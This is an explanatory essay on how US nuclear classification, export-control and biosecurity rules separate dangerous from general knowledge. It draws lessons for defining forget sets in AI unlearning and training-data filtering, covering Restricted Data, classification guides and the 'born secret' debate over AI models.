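# How nuclear, export-control and biosecurity rules separate dangerous knowledge from general knowledge, and what they suggest for AI unlearning

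## Controlling knowledge instead of materials

Since the 1940s governments have tried to control some technical knowledge, mostly about weapons and the research and equipment that could lead to them, while leaving open the related science that universities teach, companies use and journals print. Any such rule needs a boundary between the two, and regulators of nuclear energy, foreign trade and biology have drawn it in quite different ways. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem when they want a model that can explain biology to a student but cannot help somebody make a biological weapon.

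A government that wants to limit a dangerous technology can control materials, activities or information. Materials are the easiest to control. Inspectors can weigh weapons-grade uranium, guards can lock it up, and an owner who hands it over no longer has it. Activities, such as growing a dangerous pathogen or shipping specialised machinery abroad, leave less to measure. But they happen in a physical place and usually need equipment and staff, so a government can license them, inspect them or cut off their funding.

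Information is much harder to control than materials. Someone who shares a design still has it, and copying it takes almost no effort. Another competent group may work out the same result without seeing the original. Once a result is released, a court can punish whoever released it and order copies withdrawn, but readers keep what they have learned.

Withholding research can reveal that its subject is secret. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard led a group of scientists, including Enrico Fermi, who voluntarily held back results that pointed towards an atomic bomb. The US Department of Energy's official *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996) reports that Soviet intelligence analysts who read American journals in 1940 and 1941 noticed that articles on aspects of the atomic nucleus had stopped appearing. The analysts knew from earlier issues that Americans worked on the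 subject, and they correctly concluded that the United States had made it secret.

### Three families of rules

The oldest family is nuclear classification. To classify information is to declare it secret on grounds of national security, and in the United States the power to do so has two sources. Presidents use executive orders to classify information on such subjects as military plans, intelligence sources and foreign relations. For nuclear information, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954 and which created a category called Restricted Data. The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information says Congress chose a statute because it applies to all citizens, more widely than an executive order can. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section covers anyone who holds such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so a person who never worked for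 the government can break it. Passing the data on with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage carries up to life imprisonment. The maximum is ten years if the person had no such intent but had reason to believe that somebody would use the data that way. A lesser offence in the U.S. Code, disclosure to someone without authority to receive the data, carries a fine of up to $12,500.

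Export control, which restricts what may leave a country and who may receive it, works partly through international lists. The most general of these come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe, but not China. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee that coordinated East-West export controls. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, its members maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, including special materials, electronics, sensors, lasers and aerospace. They decide everything by consensus, so any member can block a change. A description published by the World Trade Organization (WTO) calls these decisions politically binding, which means that they are commitments without legal force. Each government writes the lists into its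 own legislation and decides whether to allow a given transfer, so companies and scientists answer only to national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page carries the version that members agreed in December 2025, and notes that it may take effect on different dates in different states.

US export-control law consists mainly of two sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles, defence services and related technical data, as Stony Brook University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* guidance explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover roughly everything else that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls. Their scope is therefore enormous, but only a small percentage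 of the exports they cover require a licence application.

Both sets of regulations cover information as well as objects. The ITAR calls this information "technical data". The *Technical data* entry in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines it chiefly as information required for the design, production, operation, repair or modification of a defence article. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", along with anything in the public domain. This exclusion separates dangerous knowledge from general knowledge, but it leaves open how to tell a general principle from a specific application of it.

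The EAR count some speech as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, a person who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, by a demonstration or an oral briefing, has exported it. A university laboratory can therefore fall under export law without shipping anything. The regulations also apply when somebody abroad sends American technology on to another country, and they restrict certain activities of "U.S. persons" anywhere in the world, including activities related to the spread of nuclear explosives, missiles and chemical or biological weapons.

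For each violation of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and an administrative maximum of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The bureau can also bar an offender from taking any part in transactions under the regulations, which may well hurt a trading company more than the fine. The University of Rochester's summary gives a similar criminal maximum for the ITAR, 20 years or $1 million. The ITAR's civil maximum is higher than the EAR's administrative one, at $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce and DOE*. These civil and administrative figures date from January 2025 and still apply. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation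 Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* reports that the government made no adjustment for 2026 because a shutdown had left it without the necessary price data.

Regulators do use these powers over information. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty compliance measures imposed for export violations* describes a settlement in which a US company agreed to pay $36 million for 116 violations of arms-export law, including sending technical data to China without authorisation. Penalties involving equipment can be much larger. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes an official on a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making machines, which he called the statutory maximum. The doubling rule partly explains the gap, because a conversation or an emailed drawing, unlike a shipment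 of machines, often has no price, so only the fixed sum per violation applies.

Oversight of biological research is much looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. Most other oversight consists of conditions on federal funding, including rules for dual use research of concern, which is life sciences research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm. These conditions bind institutions that accept the funding, but generally don't cover privately funded work. A laboratory that violates them mainly risks losing its grant. In May 2025, after a presidential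 order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", the National Institutes of Health stopped accepting applications for such work and announced that it intended to suspend existing awards. A July 2026 federal policy specifies which research the government will not fund.

The three sets of rules differ in what they control. Nuclear classification restricts information directly. Export control covers goods, information and some activities under one set of terms. Biological oversight applies mostly to materials (the listed agents) and activities (the funded experiments), and it gives officials few ways to keep a finished result out of a journal.

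### Dual-use, and two ways to be wrong

The boundary around dangerous knowledge is hard to draw because most of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same passage on how a virus passes from one host to another helps people who develop vaccines and might help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Export law defines "dual-use" more narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the term to items with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The EAR also cover some purely civilian and some purely military items, so "dual-use" is a loose label for what they regulate.

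But the term "dual-use" is too broad to determine what to control. Almost any useful knowledge could help somebody do harm, including school chemistry, which no government proposes to restrict. A rule has to identify knowledge that adds a lot to the danger relative to what it adds to everything else, and calling knowledge "dual-use" doesn't indicate how much it adds to either.

Any rule can make two errors: it can leave dangerous knowledge open or restrict harmless knowledge. A rule that covered only finished weapon blueprints would constantly make the first error, because a capable group could assemble much of what it needed from less complete documents. A rule that covered all of nuclear physics would rarely make that error, but it would severely hamper hospitals, power stations and physics departments. If officials keep the same test and only move the line, reducing one error will usually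 increase the other. To reduce both, they need a test that better separates dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge, so the choice of test probably matters more than how strictly they apply it.

Even a good test leaves doubtful cases, and American presidents have given opposite instructions for handling them. The Office of Nuclear and National Security Information records that Jimmy Carter's 1978 executive order told officials to choose the less restrictive designation when in doubt. The order also told them to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the possible damage. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order told them to choose the more restrictive designation. Neither order governed Restricted Data, which has its own statute, but any boundary between dangerous and general knowledge raises the same question of how to treat doubtful cases.

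A good argument for Reagan's default is that a government can release a secret document next year but cannot make a published one secret again. The difficulty is that there are so many doubtful cases. If officials keep every such document secret because it can be released later, somebody has to go back and release it, and the people who would have gained from it usually do not know that it exists. A harmful disclosure, by contrast, may have a known date and a known culprit. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to restrict too much, and that reason has little to do with the balance of harms.

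### Removing knowledge from an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from the text its developer trains it on, and its knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters with no separate entry for each fact. A developer who wants a model without some piece of dangerous knowledge can use training-data filtering, which removes the documents that contain the knowledge before the model learns from them. Another option is unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer has or shows the knowledge, for instance by adjusting the parameters until the model does badly on chosen examples. The examples of what the model should lose make up the forget set, and the examples of what it should keep make up the retain set. Both techniques need a written definition of the dangerous knowledge. Filtering requires a decision to keep or remove each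 document, and neither people nor software can make millions of such decisions consistently without a description of what to look for. Unlearning acts on whatever examples are in the forget set, so if nobody has written a definition, the choice of examples determines what counts as dangerous knowledge.

Information is hard to control inside a model for the same reasons it is hard to control in the world. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, reviews studies in which models rebuilt a deleted fact by reasoning from others that remained, and studies in which a little further training or prompting brought it back. Some methods only stop the model from giving an answer, without removing the underlying knowledge. Yang proposes using unlearning for a different purpose, to test whether a model can rediscover a scientific result it has lost. The test would require removing the result together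 with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, supporting result and chain of reasoning that leads back to it. The paper reports no experiments, but the proposal suggests how large a thorough forget set might have to be. For a piece of weapons knowledge, the closure could extend far into ordinary science, and deleting all of it would also remove a great deal of harmless knowledge.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defends its very long export-control lists by arguing that precise technical parameters let exporters work out for themselves what the rules cover, whereas broader criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. The argument applies fairly well to a forget set. An exporter can at least write to the bureau about a doubtful case, but a filter has to classify a doubtful document using only the specification. However, a developer can test the finished model,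 see which errors it makes and revise the specification, which is much quicker than amending a regulation.

Regulators have used seven main tests to decide what falls inside a boundary.

| Test | What brings something under control | Where regulators use it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | It concerns a field that the law names | US nuclear law |
| Topic | It matches a controlled entry in an official guide | Classification guides |
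| Publication status | It is neither public nor the product of research meant for open publication | Export control |
| Contribution to a performance threshold | It is peculiarly responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance | "Required" technology in export control |
| Named agent | It involves a pathogen or toxin on a list | Select agent rules |
| Expected outcome | The research could produce one of a set of listed results | Oversight of high-risk biology |
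| Level of detail | It gives the method as well as the finding | Redaction of scientific papers |

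## Restricted Data: secrecy defined by subject

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information is secret because of what it is about. The Act, in its 1954 version, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which broadly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy, which brings in reactors as well as bombs.

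A final clause excludes information that the government has declassified or formally moved to another category. *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information*, a 1995 pamphlet from the U.S. Department of Energy, lists examples of Restricted Data, including weapon blueprints, uranium enrichment, and reactors for ships and spacecraft.

The words "all data" make the definition broad. Information doesn't have to be dangerous, new, detailed or government-owned to fall under it. A trivial fact about reactor fuel counts just as a bomb design does, unless somebody has already declassified it. Officials consider the possible harm from publication only when they decide what to release. Lawyers and officials call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that the Act never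 describes the data as classified and only provides for declassifying it, which implies that it was classified to begin with.

According to *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, ordinary information is classified only if an official with specific authority decides to classify it. The official must find that the information belongs to a permitted area, that the government controls it, and that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The official also sets a level of secrecy and a duration. For Restricted Data, the Department of Energy only has to find that the information fits the definition, and the secrecy lasts indefinitely. Nuclear information, unlike ordinary information, therefore stays secret if officials do nothing.

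### Why Congress chose a whole subject

Congress began with a narrower plan. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left "basic scientific information" free and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the bill counted theory and achievable results as basic science, and the processes for achieving those results as technical information. McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction in April 1946, after almost four months of hearings and closed sessions.

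The committee had several reasons. News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada broke during the hearings, and members thought that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect technical secrets. Quist adds that the drafters found it hard to draw a line between science and technique. He also writes that Congress came to see atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable.

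Espionage explains why Congress wanted strict control, but it is a poor reason for covering a whole subject, since stiffer penalties could have protected a narrower set of secrets. A better reason is that civilian and military nuclear knowledge are hard to separate. A reactor that generates electricity can also produce material for weapons, so a rule confined to bombs would have left out much of what a bomb programme needs. But in August 1948 the Commission lifted secrecy from mathematics and a good deal of physical and biological research, so officials could evidently separate at least part of the subject once they went through it topic by topic.

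The senators didn't expect the secrecy to last, but the definition they wrote to gain a temporary advantage had no time limit. Their report, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes, described most of the secrets as "secrets of nature" that other countries would discover, and warned that the protection "grows weaker day by day".

The definition created a backlog of hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, which the Commission inherited in January 1947 and had to review before making them public. More than a year passed before it released any substantial amount of information. Scientists outside the government had trouble finding out what they could publish. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told a congressional committee in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was open, so outsiders dared to publish only what they knew was out of date.

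Critics proposed reversing the default. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, suggested that atomic data should be "born free" except in categories that Congress named, such as the manufacture and use of weapons. In 1956 an expert panel recommended that only weapons information should be born secret. The Commission replied that new findings in an area it had already declassified were open from the start. It also objected that the panel's plan would let the Defense Department decide which reactor technology to keep secret. Congress kept the existing definition of Restricted Data.

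A developer could specify a forget set in the same way, by including everything about nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and reactors, and using the retain set to put back whatever seems safe. This rule would miss little within its subject. But the model would be useless to a reactor engineer until someone had compiled the exceptions, and the Commission's experience suggests that compiling them would be most of the work.

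### What the 1954 Act loosened

By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The 1954 Act served both aims by letting companies see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules, and by making the test for declassification easier to pass. It did not narrow the definition of Restricted Data, and even added the word "design" to the clause on weapons.

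The 1946 Act allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The current test, which Counsel Stack's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* reproduces from the statute, is whether information can be published "without undue risk" to them. Almost any fact about reactors might help an adversary slightly, so an official who applied the 1946 test strictly could have released very little. The word "undue" lets officials accept a small risk for a worthwhile benefit, although the statute doesn't say how much risk is too much. The statute also requires continuous review of what remains secret.

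In 1998 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's powers over this information, issued rules telling officials not to classify nuclear information if there was "significant doubt" about the need. President Carter's order had likewise favoured openness in doubtful cases for ordinary secrets. Quist questions whether the Act permits this, because information that fits the definition is Restricted Data whether or not anyone doubts the need for secrecy. Officials therefore have no power to decide whether to classify it, only to declassify it.

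The 1954 Act also created a category with a misleading name, Formerly Restricted Data. The armed forces needed facts about the weapons they held, such as numbers and storage locations, but the special clearances for Restricted Data made these hard to get. The Act let the Commission and the Defense Department jointly move information out of Restricted Data if it related primarily to the military use of weapons and they could protect it adequately as defence information. Soldiers can see it with ordinary military clearances. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that it is still classified. Unlike most other classified information, it isn't declassified automatically after a set time.

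### Secrets the government never owned

The definition doesn't mention who creates the data, and officials argued for decades about whether it covers private work. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that he saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private work. He admitted this reading had difficulties and suggested an amendment to settle the matter, perhaps with the words "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to Congress, but Congress did not act on it.

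The question became urgent around 1960, when several American companies began exploring gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Commission drafted a regulation that would have required private parties to get a permit before sharing Restricted Data they had generated themselves. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer told the Commission that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to private data. The department later accepted the draft on the condition that it omit specific references to criminal penalties. The New York bar's atomic energy committee then objected that Congress had never clearly considered private data in 1946 or 1954, because significant private research began only afterwards. The Commission rewrote the regulation several times and never issued it.

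In practice the Commission relied on requests and contracts. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, and Quist records that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research at the Commission's request. Other firms signed contracts that involved no money but gave the Commission a legal basis for controlling what they found. This cooperation kept the question out of court. At hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980, a member of Congress asked a Department of Energy lawyer whether the threat of the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. The lawyer answered that this "may very well be true".

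The hearings also showed that private researchers were in a strange position. Department witnesses said that the Act doesn't forbid merely possessing Restricted Data. They called mandatory prepublication review of private research a particularly complex problem, and the committee concluded that the government could not require it. Inventors have less freedom, because anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy must apply for a patent or report the invention to the department, which can then ask for a secrecy order on the application. Of the 1,117 such orders the department renewed in the year before the hearings, 76 covered privately owned applications. The committee postponed its conclusions about Restricted Data because it had not yet received newly released court documents.

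The 1998 rules finally set a procedure for determining that privately generated information was Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could make that determination, and had to do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this power on 26 June 2001, on certain information about SILEX, a privately developed process for separating isotopes with lasers. The department's 1995 pamphlet had already listed laser isotope separation as an example of Restricted Data. But if such information is secret from birth, it is hard to see why it should need a senior official's signature. For private work, the rules brought back something close to the official act that the statute had made unnecessary. They probably made the law fairer, because an inventor who receives a written decision at least knows where the boundary is.

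### The constitutional objection

A law that makes a whole subject secret is hard to reconcile with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech. The main test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine's lawyers argued that the Act was overbroad, because it banned communicating anything within the definition, regardless of where it came from or how widely available it was. They also argued that the Act was vague, because an ordinary citizen had no fair way to learn what was still secret.

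The government replied that Congress had needed automatic secrecy so that nobody could release sensitive information before officials had a chance to assess it, and that courts should defer to Congress's judgment of the danger. This reasonably supports a short delay while officials look at a new result, but not indefinite secrecy. It also leaves unclear how officials are supposed to assess private work that nobody has to show them. The government's better defence against the charge of overbreadth is that the Act's serious offences depend on what a person intended or had reason to expect.

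The judge issued a preliminary injunction and found the Act neither vague nor overbroad, but the case ended before an appeals court could rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls it the only case in which a court "squarely addressed" born secrets. But the House Committee on Government Operations reported that the judge never expressly discussed the concept and at most accepted it tacitly. The committee's reading seems right, because the judge relied on his finding that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He was ruling on dangerous information, so his decision leaves open whether the government could suppress a harmless fact merely because of its subject.

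### Could an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Act may already apply to AI models. Both work at Princeton, Henderson as a professor of computer science and public affairs. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Restricted Data is secret whoever creates it and however they arrive at it, so information that a model derives can qualify.
2. A synthesis of public sources can also qualify, as the government successfully argued against *The Progressive*.
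3. A model whose output contains instructions for a nuclear weapon may therefore be communicating Restricted Data.
4. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters) and users can retrieve such information from them, the weights themselves may be born secret. With a closed model, which the developer runs on its own machines behind filters, perhaps only the outputs are.
5. Developers have warned publicly that their models might help people build weapons of mass destruction, so a court could find that they had reason to believe the information would cause injury.

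If all this holds, the government could seek an injunction before a developer releases a model. Zhang and Henderson add that federal law might override state rules on the same risk, including parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law.

The text of the Act supports the first step, but the Justice Department doubted it in 1965 and no higher court has settled it. The second step depends on one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which doesn't bind other courts. The third step doesn't adequately address who is communicating. The offence applies to a person who has the data and discloses them, but a developer may never have seen the output, and the user who asked for it may be the only human involved.

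The wording of the offence gives some support to the argument about open weights, because it covers items "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. But a model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, and nobody can readily identify the secret ones. Whether users can retrieve the information also depends on how hard they try. A model might count as harmless one year and as born secret the next because somebody found a better prompt. That would be odd, since born-secret status is supposed to begin at creation.

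Intent is probably the weakest step. A developer can warn that future models could be dangerous without having reason to believe that particular data will be used to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson answer that the judge in 1979 largely assumed the publisher had the required state of mind once he thought the article dangerous. But that was a civil suit for an injunction, and a prosecutor would have to prove state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Their reading would also penalise developers who speak openly about risk and favour those who keep quiet.

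Mark and Scher analyze a different proposal, a law to classify AI research itself, but their reasoning is relevant here. They expect courts to treat such classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which courts allow only when publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't communicate anything between people. If so, the government could more easily stop the release of a model's weights than suppress a single answer from the model, even though the weights contain far more harmless knowledge.

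They also argue that agencies need clear authority from Congress to regulate matters of great economic or political importance, and that no agency has such authority to classify AI research. The government could reply that Congress granted this authority for nuclear information in 1954. A court might still doubt that a definition written for reactor and bomb data authorises control over a general-purpose technology. The government's case would be strongest for a model that reliably produced accurate, undisclosed weapon designs, and much weaker for one that merely contained a lot of knowledge about nuclear physics.

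Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. For now, they want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. That may be difficult because, as FAS notes, guidance precise enough to identify a technical secret usually has to be classified too. A developer without security clearances could search a model for nuclear information and still not know which answers were secret.

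## Classification guides: dividing a subject into secret and open topics

When a law makes a whole subject secret, people who work in it need to know which parts officials have since opened. American officials tell them through classification guides, which list specific kinds of statement about a subject, called topics, and record whether each is secret and at what level. The method is slightly older than the Atomic Energy Act. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, developed it in 1945 and 1946, when everything the project had learned was secret and its leaders had to decide what to release.

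### The Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee

The first rules covered a single publication. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote the rules for it with Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves. According to Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, a piece of information had to meet at least one condition in each of three groups:

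1. It was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew and from the project's success.
3. It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

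The rules also excluded anything about the actual construction of a bomb.

The college-laboratory condition allowed Smyth to include some facts that bore on bombs, as long as a rival could find them with little effort. It measures a secret's value by the time and labour a rival would need to replace it, and it's specific enough for two reviewers to argue about. But the people who estimated that time and labour already knew the answers, which may have made the discoveries look easier than they were.

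The project's leaders accepted that the report would help other countries. *Declassifying Classified Information* gives two of their reasons for publishing it anyway. They thought citizens needed some general knowledge to judge atomic policy. They also thought project staff, who were eager to talk and under pressure from the press, would protect the remaining secrets better if they knew what they could discuss.

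In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on the rest of the project's information. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They did not believe that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term. They thought close control probably made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would leave the country disastrously weaker after perhaps twenty years.

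The committee divided the project's work into six areas and sorted the information in each into three classes:

- Class I was basic science with little direct application to production or military use. The committee recommended releasing it immediately.
- Class II was information of great value to science or peaceful atomic energy that also mattered for production or military use. Its release was to depend on how likely and how close war seemed.
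- Class III was information with immediate military application and little other value, such as the number of bombs in stock. It was to stay secret until the threat of atomic warfare had really fallen.

Most of what we would now call dual-use knowledge fell into Class II. The committee did not judge this knowledge by its content alone, since the same fact could reasonably be secret in a tense year and open in a calm one. That seems to me to describe the problem correctly, but it gives a reviewer very little guidance. In practice, Class II stayed secret for the time being.

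President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide is dated 30 March 1946. The committee had advised against distributing the whole guide, because a full list of topics would give an overall picture of the project, so officials prepared six guides and gave reviewers only the ones they needed.

### How a guide works

The current regulation, 10 CFR 1045, defines a classification guide as a written record of detailed instructions that "explicitly identifies whether specific information is classified". For classified information, the guide also gives the category, such as Restricted Data, and the level. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which contains the regulation's full text, sets out three levels. Information is Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security,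 Secret (the level of most Restricted Data) if the damage would be serious, and Confidential if disclosure would cause "undue risk".

An invented product shows how topics work. Suppose a government wants to protect the Harbour biscuit, a ration that stays crisp for ten years because of its coating. Its guide might include these entries:

| Topic | Status |
|---|---|
| The fact that the biscuit has a coating | Unclassified |
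| The fact that the coating keeps the biscuit crisp | Unclassified |
| The fact that the coating contains a plant wax | Confidential |
| The name of the wax | Secret |
| The amount of wax and the temperature at which bakers apply it | Secret |

All five entries concern the same coating and differ only in how specific they are. A reviewer can pass a leaflet that says a coating keeps biscuits crisp, but must mark it Secret if it also names the wax, even if the rest is routine. The third entry is the hardest to classify because it doesn't give a recipe but does save a rival from testing fats and sugars.

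Nuclear officials make similar distinctions. Under the regulation, they presume that general descriptions of how a country produces nuclear material are open, and that details of the critical steps are secret. They also presume that the date, place and approximate size of an American nuclear test are open, if the size is given only as a broad range.

General information is sometimes more valuable than specific information, though. The attack on Hiroshima showed every other government that a fission bomb was possible, even though it revealed no design. *Declassifying Classified Information* points out that countries can pursue a goal with confidence once they know somebody has reached it. So a classification guide needs a separate entry for the fact that something exists or works, and officials can't assume this fact is harmless because it is vague.

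Only trained people may apply a nuclear guide. The regulation calls them Restricted Data derivative classifiers because they derive each decision from guidance approved by someone else. They may be government employees or contractors, they work only in subjects they know, and they must repeat their training every two years. They can decide that a document contains a secret, but they can't declassify it without separate authority. If the author wants to publish the document, it normally goes to the Department of Energy for review.

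Now suppose a baker writes that three other waxes failed. No entry covers failed attempts, although knowing about them would save a rival months. Under the regulation, a classifier who finds no relevant topic can't decide the case and must ask the agency's responsible official whether another guide applies. If none does, the document goes to the department's Director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to check existing guidance. If that guidance doesn't settle the matter, the Director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the document. Everyone must treat the document as at least Secret in the meantime. The decision then goes into a guide where appropriate.

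The Army was stricter in 1946 and refused to let anyone publish an item unless the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guide was supposed to give broad guidance and leave details to the reviewers, and they soon won the argument. Today a gap in the guide delays publication but does not keep information secret indefinitely.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army in 1947, reduced the waiting by also listing open topics. Its 1948 *Guide to Unclassified Fields or Topics of Research* described areas where secrets were unlikely to turn up, and laboratory directors could release reports in those areas themselves. Quist records that more than half of the technical papers the Commission's laboratories published in 1949 were released this way. For work far from any secret, using a list of safe fields probably takes much less work than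 checking every paper against a list of dangerous topics.

A guide also depends on how carefully people apply it. Between 1971 and 1978 the Commission and its successors reviewed about 2.8 million documents and declassified about half of them. Many reviewers were technical experts with little training in classification, and each document needed only one review instead of the usual two. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly one a minute per person. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later found that 6% of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret. In 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a mistakenly declassified report, said to contain significant weapon design information, in the open section of the laboratory's library. The department eventually ordered staff to protect all the programme's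 declassified documents as if they were still secret until they were reviewed again.

### Why a keyword list is not a guide

In 1996 the Department of Energy produced *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a public booklet of words and phrases that might indicate nuclear secrets. It was meant for people who handle government files, because many older documents contained unmarked nuclear secrets. The department describes the booklet as only an awareness tool and states that it "is not a classification guide."

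A topic pairs a statement with a decision about its classification, while a keyword is only a reason to ask somebody qualified. Many of the booklet's entries are ordinary physics terms or place names that also appear in harmless textbooks and newspapers. A document with none of them could still be secret, because the department warns that the list is incomplete and an author can describe a secret in other words. A search for "wax" would flag a candle catalogue and miss a recipe that called for "the shiny layer from palm leaves". A developer who filtered an AI model's training data by keyword alone would likewise remove some harmless documents and keep some dangerous ones.

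The department can publish the list partly because the list is so imprecise. It restricts even its unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

### Reasons for opening or closing a topic

The Tolman Committee listed eight reasons for releasing information, including scientific progress, industrial progress and the fact that outsiders already knew it. Its three reasons against release were harm to military security, to America's position in international discussions, and to patents. Later officials revised the list several times, but most of their reasons concern what outsiders already know, what they could easily work out, what American industry needs, and how much the information would help someone build a weapon.

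Information can stay classified even after it has been published. In 1947 the Commission told its staff that foreign publications after March 1946 did not by themselves justify declassifying certain topics. Under the current regulation, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, and people with access to nuclear secrets must not comment on the accuracy of what they find in print. The reasoning is that a published claim may be wrong or go unnoticed, and an official who confirms it removes the doubt. This is a good argument for keeping quiet about obscure claims, but when every specialist already accepts a claim, confirming it reveals little and secrecy makes officials look foolish. The regulation therefore has officials consider whether information is so widely known that classifying it "would cast doubt on the credibility" of the system.

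Since the Smyth Report, decisions about what to classify have taken into account how easily others could work something out. The Tolman Committee favoured releasing information that others could readily obtain by theory or minor experiments. It considered and rejected a broader reason for release, that some information can't be kept secret. Several senior reviewers came close to that view in August 1946, when they told Groves that the facts of nature "cannot long be kept as classified information". The committee's narrower reason is easier to apply, because a reviewer can estimate the cost of an experiment more reliably than how long a secret will last.

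Officials opened reactor technology to meet industry's needs. In a special review in 1955 and 1956, reviewers examined 30,773 secret reports of possible commercial use, declassified 10,916 and downgraded another 8,574 to Confidential. By 1960 nearly all information on isolating and handling plutonium was open for use in the power industry. Quist notes that it was equally open to anyone who wanted plutonium for weapons. Officials had judged the civilian benefit worth that risk, and a single rule for the whole subject would leave no room for such a judgement.

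The main reason to keep a topic secret is that it could help someone build a weapon. Under the regulation, officials consider whether information would significantly assist adversaries who want to develop or improve nuclear weapons, and the 2018 revision added a question about terrorists. Even old information can stay secret. The Department of Energy argues in its keyword booklet that a weapon based on a 40-year-old design would be as great a threat in an adversary's hands as a modern one.

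Officials then have to weigh these reasons against each other. In 1950 the Commission's general test was whether releasing information would help the American atomic programme more than a potential enemy's. That is hard to reconcile with the strict test in the 1946 Act, which did not allow officials to weigh benefits. By 1974 the Commission was using different standards for different fields. According to *Declassifying Classified Information*, slowing hostile nations mattered more than American progress in one field, while the priority was reversed in another. A single rule for the whole subject would have been too strict for reactors or too loose for weapons.

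In 1947 and 1948, Commission officials withheld documents about wartime radiation experiments on people because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The regulation now forbids classifying information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment.

### Keeping a record of releases

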